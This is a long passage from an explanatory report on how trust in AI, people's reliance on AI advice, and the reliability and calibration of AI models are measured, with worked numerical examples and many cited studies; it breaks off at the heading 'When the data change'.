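*Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* presents 30 statements that give separate scores for ability, integrity, transparency, lack of bias and vigilance, plus one for overall trust. The researchers started with 57 statements, reduced the list after surveying 883 people, and confirmed the structure with another 1,204. Older scales correlated mainly with the overall score and less with the specific ones. Separate scores can help show which aspect of trust has changed. If a travel assistant still finds the cheapest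 fares but its owner starts selling the top place in its answers, users who know about the deal should rate its integrity lower but its ability about the same.

Users seem to separate ability from character, but they may not make finer distinctions. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-statement scale based on the three grounds that Mayer and colleagues proposed for trust between people. Benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.97, so the researchers merged them and kept competence separate. Sun, Liu and colleagues found the same grouping in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), after two waves of surveys in China and the United States. People can tell a kind colleague from an honest one after watching them for a few months, but they may have too little evidence to do the same with a chatbot.

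Sometimes people struggle to make even the broad distinctions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 cases in which an AI judged whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and had difficulty telling the three apart. That may be reasonable when a system's only output is a prediction, because there is little to judge besides its accuracy.

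### Whether distrust is just low trust

Averaging the ratings of all 12 statements in the Trust in Automation Scale makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because ratings of the two had correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 in their data. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) disagree in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. In their study, 1,485 people each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system behaving well and the other badly. The chatbot that behaved badly claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

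A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the ratings better than a model with one factor. The RMSEA, a common index of misfit, fell from 0.157 to 0.103. This was still above the researchers' limit of 0.06 for a good fit, though two other indices were acceptable. Positive feelings also correlated moderately with trust but only weakly with distrust. McGrath and colleagues found two factors as well, and the item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both, perhaps because people can be wary of a system they think well of.

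The wording could have caused the split, because the five distrust statements are criticisms and the trust statements are mostly praise. People who agree with whatever they read will rate both kinds highly, which tends to separate the statements into two groups regardless of their topic. Researchers have found such splits in questionnaires about usability and the look of websites, and concluded that they did not reflect two separate qualities. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that a theory supports the distinction for trust. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot write good poems and invent scientific references may have grounds for both high trust and high distrust, while a newcomer has grounds for neither.

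One dimension is arguably enough to describe this person, since she trusts the chatbot with poems and not with references, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. But the example still reveals a weakness in the single score. Suppose the newcomer answers 2 to all 12 statements and the experienced user answers 6 to all of them. With the negative ratings reversed, they score 3.7 and 4.3. Anyone looking at these middling scores would think the two had similar views. Reporting trust and distrust separately, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem and does no harm even if trust and distrust turn out to be opposites.

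### Why equal scores may not mean equal trust

A scale has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same degree of trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire rather than from a difference in trust. Suppose a translator replaces "wary" in "I am wary of the system" with a word closer to "alert". Staying alert is sensible with any system, so readers of the translation agree with the statement by 2 points more on average. Their overall score is then 0.17 lower (2 divided by 12 items), although they trust the system as much as readers of the English version do.

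Researchers usually test for invariance in stages. They first check that the statements form the same factors in each group. They then check that the loadings match, so that a given increase in trust raises the rating of a statement by the same amount in every group. Third, they check that the intercepts match, so that people with the same baseline level of trust give a statement the same rating on average, whichever group they belong to. The mistranslated statement would fail this third check. If the loadings match but the intercepts do not, researchers can still compare how trust relates to age or use in the two groups, but they cannot safely compare average scores.

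*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) reports a related procedure with 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia, who watched a short video about facial recognition. Beltrão and colleagues had to drop two of the 11 statements before comparing the countries, because one about competence worked badly in Singapore and Estonia and one about risk worked badly in Malaysia and Mongolia. They describe the scale's invariance across countries as partial, which they consider enough for studying how trust relates to other things.

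The same worry applies to the Melbourne and KPMG index, on which Nigeria scored about two points higher than Finland. Wording and answering habits could explain part of that gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

### Trust scores and what people do

Intentions are easier to predict than behaviour. Kopka and colleagues had 385 people in Britain read a description of a patient's symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The participants then saw advice from an AI and chose again. Among the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice, switching to the advised option correlated at 0.35 with trust on the new health scale, 0.24 with trust on the Trust in Automation Scale and 0.07 with a general propensity to trust technology.

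These correlations correspond to about 12 percent, 6 percent and less than 1 percent of the variation in switching, far below the 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues reported for intentions. With so few participants, it is uncertain whether the new scale correlates more strongly with switching than the old one. A single yes-or-no decision is a noisy measure of behaviour, which lowers the correlations. But participants filled in the questionnaires after deciding, and people who have just taken advice have a reason to say they trust it, which may have raised the correlations.

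People can also turn to AI for reasons that a trust scale doesn't measure. In the interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, one student who called AI "terrible at math" used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Others liked being able to ask without anyone judging them. The interviewees were eight computer science students describing their own habits, so the study compares two kinds of self-report. Still, it offers a plausible reason why a better trust score might not change how much people use a tool.

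People's accounts of their own AI use may be unreliable too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. Participants used it on 47 percent of tasks, whereas a separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33 percent. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38 and 20 percent. Hardly anyone expected to use AI to add 27 and 56, but many participants did.

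Yu and colleagues did not measure trust, and because they compared two groups, they cannot tell which individuals misjudged themselves. People may also be more tempted to use a readily available chatbot in an experiment than at home. Still, people need little trust in a chatbot to ask it for a sum they can check in their heads. Habit may matter more than trust. In another of their experiments, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5 percent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone.

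### What a trust score is good for

Trust scores are most useful for comparisons within one study, where everyone answers the same questions about the same material. Designers can use them to compare two versions of a system, or use the three-statement scale to follow a team's trust over a month. Separate scores for ability and integrity can help them find out what lowered people's trust. Comparisons between studies are riskier because the video or description people see affects their answers, as Beltrão and colleagues point out.

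Beltrão and colleagues tried to give questionnaire scores a more general meaning by also asking people to describe their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". They started with seven descriptions but merged them into four because, in one of their two studies, the scores for neighbouring descriptions were too similar. They recommend moderate to high trust and treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for facial recognition, one of the systems they studied. It does not suit every system, because complete trust in a pocket calculator is fine and even moderate trust in an app that diagnoses at random is far too much.

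Ventura and colleagues asked people to estimate the accuracy of each prediction, so they could compare the estimates with the AI's actual record. This made excessive trust easier to detect. A trust score can also be a warning without such estimates. If designers give an app a friendlier voice and its trust score rises from 4.1 to 5.0 while its error rate stays the same, they have probably made its users less careful.

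## Measuring whether people follow AI advice when they should

Researchers give people questions with known answers, show them an AI's recommendations, and record when they follow the advice. Questionnaires don't record this behavior, which is needed to tell whether, for example, a friendlier voice makes an app's users less careful.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual study design comes from research on how people use each other's advice. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system, in which an advisor gives advice and a judge makes the decision.

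In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's verdict, kept or changed their answer, and rated their confidence again. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 12 cents. About half of the participants also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI.

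Other experiments add steps to the task. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to identify the features the AI had highlighted before they could answer again, which made it harder to skip the advice without reading it.

The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone. If she first calls a review genuine and switches to "fake" after the AI calls it fake, the AI very probably changed her mind. If her first answer was already "fake", her final answer shows little about the AI's influence.

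### Agreement rate, switch rate and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither rate depends on whether the advice was right, so someone who gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one raises both as much as someone who corrects a mistake by following the AI.

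When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, the AI estimates 300 km, and she changes her answer to 240 km. The weight of advice is 40/100, or 0.4. It would have been 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

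People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an advisor's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32 percent of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37 percent towards those with a neutral description and 48 percent towards those who sounded good. Bailey and colleagues consider 50 percent rational when the advice is well meant and independent, because averaging two such estimates usually improves accuracy. But halfway is too far if the advisor is much less accurate than the person receiving the advice, and not far enough if the advisor is much more accurate. The formula for the weight of advice doesn't include the correct answer, so a weight of 0.4 (moving 40 percent of the way) could be too high or too low.

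An average weight on advice can also hide differences between individuals. As *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out, a mean of 0.3 may look like a compromise when people are using a mixture of strategies. For example, three in ten might adopt the advice completely while the rest ignore it. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), the mean was 0.51 among investors who revised their portfolios but 0.41 after including the 77 who changed nothing.

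The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It gives a negative number when someone moves away from the advice and a number above 1 when they overshoot it. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1, which can mask the real size of the effect, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* also describes a version that uses absolute distances to stay between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the change. Suppose a doctor estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 60 percent. With this version, she scores 0.25 whether she moves up to 45 or down to 30.

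### Eight ways a decision can go

To judge whether a person relied on AI advice appropriately, researchers need to know whether the person's first answer, the advice and the person's final answer were each right or wrong. There are eight possible combinations, and Raees and Papangelis found three competing ways of classifying them in their review of the field.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
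|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
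| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the person's first answer, so following wrong advice is over-reliance even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. Every case that ends in a right answer counts as appropriate, so the share of appropriate decisions equals the person's final accuracy.

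The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out the four rows in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all the same, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the person drops an answer that the AI shared, something other than reliance explains the change. Over-reliance then means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

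The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, is about whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Its labels can be confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person dropped a wrong answer and accepted correct advice, even though this is presumably what advice is for.

Schemmer and colleagues compute two scores from their four remaining rows. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's initial errors that she corrected, counting only cases where the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially correct answers that she kept, counting only cases where the advice was wrong.

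$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{own errors corrected after right advice}}{\text{own errors followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{own right answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{own right answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to believe the AI or herself would score 1 on each.

### A hundred decisions worked through

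Suppose a person makes 100 yes/no decisions. Her first answers are right in 60 cases, the AI is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 48 cases (80 percent of 60), only the AI in 32, only the person in 12, and neither in 8.

A selective user corrects her answer in 24 of the 32 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, and keeps it in 6 of the 12 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. The table compares her with someone who always follows the AI and with someone who settles every disagreement correctly. None of the three changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

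| | Cases | Selective user | Always follows | Perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final answers right** | **100** | **78** | **80** | **92** |
| Relative AI reliance | | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative self-reliance | | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

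The blind follower ends up with 80 right answers and the selective user with 78, even though the selective user can partly tell good advice from bad. She accepted right advice 75 percent of the time and wrong advice 50 percent of the time. If she had switched to the AI's answer in the same number of disagreements but picked them at random, she would have ended up with about 74 right answers.

She rejected too much advice from an AI that was usually right. The AI was right in 32 of their 44 disagreements. She rejected its advice in 14 of the 44, which prevented 6 errors but caused 8. Rejecting advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong.

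The two scores don't show this because they are shares of groups of different sizes. Her final number of right answers is 48 + 32 × relative AI reliance + 12 × relative self-reliance, so a change in the first score affects her total almost three times as much as an equal change in the second. To get more right answers than the follower, she would have to keep her own right answer in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 6, or correct 27 of the 32 errors instead of 24.

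The agreement and switch rates would be even less informative here. The selective user ends up agreeing with the AI in 86 of the 100 decisions and switches in 30 of the 44 disagreements. Another user could have the same rates after accepting all 12 pieces of wrong advice and only 18 of the 32 pieces of right advice, and would finish with 66 right answers. A user who accepted 30 pieces of right advice and no wrong advice would also have these rates, but would finish with 90 right answers.

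Even with perfect discrimination, a user who only chooses between her own answer and the AI's will still get the 8 cases wrong where both were wrong. In a yes/no task, she could get these right too if she realised that both had made a mistake, but their answers would be the same, so she would not have a disagreement as a warning.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how accurate a person's decisions can be when she is advised by an AI that does better than chance on yes/no decisions. If she can't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones, she cannot expect to beat its accuracy, whatever share of them she follows. If the AI is right 80 times in 100 and she follows fewer than 60 of its recommendations, she will certainly be less accurate than it is. She has overridden more than 40 recommendations, of which at most 20 were wrong,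 so she has rejected more right ones than wrong ones.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The selective user, with 78 right answers, fails this test, and so does the follower, who only equals the AI. *Always follow* may still be the best available policy. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should go with whichever is better on average, the person or the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a different standard, the best result anyone could get by combining the person's information with the AI's.

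Either score can also be misleading when read alone. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw no explanations had a relative AI reliance of 30 percent and a relative self-reliance of 72 percent. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants still gave up 28 percent of their right answers for wrong advice, so they switched to wrong advice almost as often as to right advice. This suggests that they tended to keep their own answers whether or not the advice was right. Participants who saw explanations switched to right advice 39 percent of the time and to wrong advice 31 percent of the time. That is a somewhat better sign, though the rise from 30 to 39 percent was only just statistically significant.

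Rejecting the AI's corrections did little harm in that experiment because the researchers picked reviews with equal numbers of right and wrong AI verdicts, so that there would be enough of each to study. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but anyone who always followed it on these reviews would have got half of the answers right, slightly fewer than participants managed alone. With the AI's usual mix of verdicts, rejecting 70 percent of the corrections it offered would have led to many wrong answers.

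### What existing studies can and can't tell us

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view, and two the dominance view.

These differences make it hard to compare results. The selective user follows wrong advice in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, so on the traditional view her over-reliance rate is 70 percent. That includes 8 cases where she would have made the same mistake without the AI. If we count only the 12 cases where she would have been right without it, she follows wrong advice in 6, or 50 percent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those 6 by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 14 percent. A reader who found 70 percent in one study and 14 percent in another might reasonably think the participants had behaved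 differently.

"Appropriate reliance" can also mean only accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with and without explanations (38 and 40 percent), and the researchers warn against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise their accuracy.

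In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers who do small online tasks for pay. Many of the tasks were unrelated to what they knew, and a 12-cent bonus gives people little incentive to think hard. Rosbach and colleagues instead tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from an AI. In about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led them to change a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants depended less on the AI, so results from novices may not carry over to specialists, although evidence from 28 people and one task is preliminary.

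Twenty of the studies also asked for a decision before showing the advice. This number is partly due to how Raees and Papangelis chose the studies. They left out those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and the appropriateness scores require a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues object to this two-step design because people outside the laboratory often see the AI's answer before they have one of their own, and because people may cling to their first guess.

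Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice probably makes them look more independent than they usually are. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, mention earlier research that used this step to reduce over-reliance. In their own experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, and those who overestimated their performance relied less on the AI. A first answer gives such people something to defend. If a first answer does make people rely less on the AI, studies with this design underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary use and overestimate how often they reject right advice.

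### Chatbots and agents

All these measures need a question with a right answer and advice that the user can accept or reject as a whole. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord may have neither. She reads a draft, asks for a firmer tone, deletes a paragraph and keeps a sentence about her deposit that misstates the law. She gave no answer of her own before seeing the advice, and she accepted only part of it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot can shape how a user frames a problem over several turns, which makes its influence hard to trace.

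Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text users keep in their final version and whether they open its sources. These would be useful measures of reliance, but they wouldn't show whether users rely too much, since keeping a paragraph word for word is fine if the paragraph is right. For tasks without a correct answer, they propose counting it as over-reliance when a user relies on the chatbot and doesn't get the desired result. This would count some bad luck as over-reliance, because a driver who follows a route planner that is right 99 times in 100 has not relied on it too much just because it once sends her to a closed road.

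Planting errors in a chatbot's replies solves part of the problem, because researchers then know exactly what a careful user should catch. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people use a GPT-4 chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers inserted plausible false statements into its replies and measured how much these affected the final answers. They also logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections. Some had doubts and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted its false statement.

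This is closer to everyday use than judging hotel reviews, but planted errors can only show how often people follow bad advice, not how often they reject good advice. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so the results are weak evidence of how much people would rely on it by choice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, fit the standard experiment even less well. A person who has an agent book a trip may see only the finished itinerary. She has to decide whether to hand over the task, what to check, and when to take over. Checking takes time, which none of the scores above account for.

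Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, show how a measure could include it. Their test has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to delegate to a partner, check its work, help it or take over. They score each choice against the one with the lowest expected cost. In one scenario, a check costs 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046, so the right choice is to skip it. Six of the seven participants checked anyway. However, the participants were language models, and Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice only because they had specified how often each partner fails and what each failure costs. The person booking a trip would need at least rough estimates of both for her own agent.

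## How the reliability of a neural network is measured and when the figure stops applying

Someone whose AI agent books her trips needs to know at least roughly how often it gets a booking wrong. To find out, somebody has to give the agent a sample of bookings, check each result and count the correct ones. A reliability figure is the share of correct outputs in such a sample. It estimates the share the agent would get right among all the bookings that the sample came from.

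The estimate has a margin of error, which shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of correct outputs and *n* is the number of cases, which the testers pick at random. If the agent gets 90 percent of 100 bookings right, the margin at 95 percent confidence is about 6 points either way. With 1,000 bookings, it is about 2 points. The margin only accounts for chance in picking the cases. If all 1,000 bookings were domestic flights, the margin would be just as narrow, but the 90 percent figure might not apply to a user who wants a ferry to Greece.

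### How much testing rare failures need

The formula breaks down when a system passes every test, because it then gives a margin of zero, and no number of passes can prove that a system never fails. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a system gets through *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The rule follows from the chance that a system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* tests:

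$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Passing 300 tests without a failure indicates a failure rate below about 1 percent, because a system that failed once in 100 cases would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if they find one. Someone also has to check every output, which takes a specialist's time for medical scans. Even at one failure in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would make 100 errors a day.

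The test questions also have to be independent. Asking about 30 facts in ten wordings each gives 300 questions, but a network that gets a fact wrong in one wording will often get it wrong in the others. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 30 independent questions, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. A study of seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections found that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026, summarising a report by the broadcaster NPR). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Another study, by Forum AI, found that 90 percent of election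 answers failed (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026). That test covered accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so an accurate answer could still fail. Sourcing problems also made up most of Gemini's failures in a BBC study of news answers (reported in Tech Brew, 2025).

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Testers can also ask a model how confident it is in each answer. For example, a chatbot might answer 100 questions, giving a confidence of 90 percent for 60 of its answers and 60 percent for the other 40. If 48 answers in the first group and 28 in the second are right, its accuracy is 76 percent.

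Model calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

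The chatbot's ECE is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.7 − 0.6|, or 0.10. It is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. These errors nearly cancel when averaged, so its average confidence is 78 percent and its accuracy is 76 percent.

Discrimination is how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The chatbot's AUROC is only 0.57, because half of its 24 wrong answers also have a confidence of 90 percent.

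Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If the chatbot's developer changed every "90 percent" to "80 percent" and every "60 percent" to "70 percent", its ECE would fall to zero but its AUROC would stay at 0.57. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is right 60 percent of the time and attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

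### How well calibrated the models are

Language models are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with questions on general knowledge, science, logic, reading and life expectancy, and also had them judge ready-made answers, about half of which were false. Average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy 79 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

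The size of the overconfidence depended on how hard the questions were, because the models' confidence changed too little with difficulty. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and stated how confident they were that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers worked out the true probability from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34 percent and the true probability was about 10 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 81 percent and the true probability was 92 percent.

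The 9-point gap therefore depends partly on the questions. An easier test could have made the same models look underconfident, as most of them were on the science and reading questions. The gap also varied with the type of model. On life expectancy, the five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5 percent, very close to their score of 54.2 percent. The other six averaged 66.5 percent confidence but scored 52.8 percent.

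Some newer models are better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reported an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, and a human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was also about eight times the 0.025 that Michael and colleagues found for it on life expectancy. The settings may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that a model's ECE on one set of questions is a poor predictor of its ECE on another.

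### What it costs to withhold doubtful answers

A developer could reduce a model's errors by having it decline to answer when its confidence is low. The number of correct answers this loses depends on how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Yona and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. The studies they cite used older models. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini got 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

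Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25 percent were wrong, with almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. They chose the confidence scores to resemble those of real models. To reduce its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, the simulated model had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28 percent, and the loss would fall below 5 percent only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

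The 5 percent is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. The share of wrong answers among those a user receives matters more to her, and it is higher. The table shows what would happen to 100 questions.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
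| Declines, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| Declines, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| Declines, AUROC 0.95 | At least 71 | 5 | At most 24 | At most 7% |

With an AUROC of 0.71, the model declines 59 questions and still gets about one in eight of its answers wrong. Under the simulation's distributions, it would have to withhold roughly 97 percent of its correct answers to reduce that error rate to 5 percent.

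Newer models' confidence doesn't clearly separate right answers from wrong ones any better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROC for 33 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.79, slightly below its predecessor's 0.81, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.77 and GPT-5.4 only 0.65. GPT-5.4's score varied by subject, from 0.54, where its confidence was nearly uninformative, to 0.82.

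In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 108 medical questions. The true value could be a good deal lower, because GPT-5 got 94 percent of the questions right, which left only about six wrong answers to compare with the rest.

The result also depends on when researchers ask the model for its confidence. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 in mathematics when it stated its confidence before solving the problem, and 0.79 when it stated it afterwards. The gain was much smaller for recalling facts. A user may therefore learn very little by asking a chatbot whether it can solve a mathematics problem before it has tried.

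### Choosing the cases to count

The 13.9 percent figure for voting answers is an average over seven chatbots and describes few of them well. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT was wrong or out of date about one time in ten, Copilot one in four and Claude one in three. The average is therefore the wrong reference class for someone who uses only one of these. News reports often quote the top of the range instead. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found chatbots getting basic information wrong at rates "as high as 48 percent". A user would see a lower error rate overall unless they had picked the worst case.

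Rankings can also change with the questions. When the British consumer organisation Which? tested AI tools on a range of topics, Perplexity had the highest score. On the money questions, Perplexity and ChatGPT tied for the lowest accuracy score, at 58 percent, and Gemini had the highest, at 67 percent. The two results may have been scored differently, but a person choosing a chatbot for pension advice would do better to look at the results for the money questions.

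Whether a person or a machine is more reliable can depend on which cases are used to compare them. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a comparison between doctors and a diagnostic system may have different results for the whole population, the local community, a particular patient group or people with a particular disease. Suppose a system diagnoses 97 percent of 900 patients correctly but only 77 percent of another 100, who belong to a minority group. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent. A doctor who is right 90 percent of the time with both groups is less reliable than the system overall but more reliable for the minority group.

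A minority patient should prefer the figure for her own group, but she could also be grouped by her age, her medical history or the machine that scanned her. Each added detail narrows the reference class and leaves fewer cases to count. With 100 patients, the system's figure of 77 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points. With only 20 patients like her, the margin would be about 18 points, and the data may include nobody who matches her in every respect. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of detail over all others. Philosophers call this the generality problem when they ask whether a reliable process justifies a belief. Testers can at least report results for the groups where they expect differences, and include enough people from each.

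### Uneven ability on similar tasks

People often judge each other's abilities by extrapolation. An accountant who can work out a complicated capital gains tax bill can almost certainly explain what capital gains tax is. This kind of inference is much less safe with a neural network. ODI, a British research institute that studies data, tested models on questions about public services and found "extremely high variance and a 'long tail'" in all of them. A model's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next question. The models also became less accurate when the researchers gave them examples to follow, a common technique for getting better answers. A model's success rate on the same question can therefore change with what comes before it in the prompt.

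A chatbot's reliability can also vary with language. Stanford HAI's audit of six commercial chatbots on current news found a performance gap in Hindi. The audit covered six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. An English source may report different figures from a local one. The success rate someone sees when using a chatbot in English may therefore not apply to a Hindi-speaking relative to whom they recommend it.

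### When the data change

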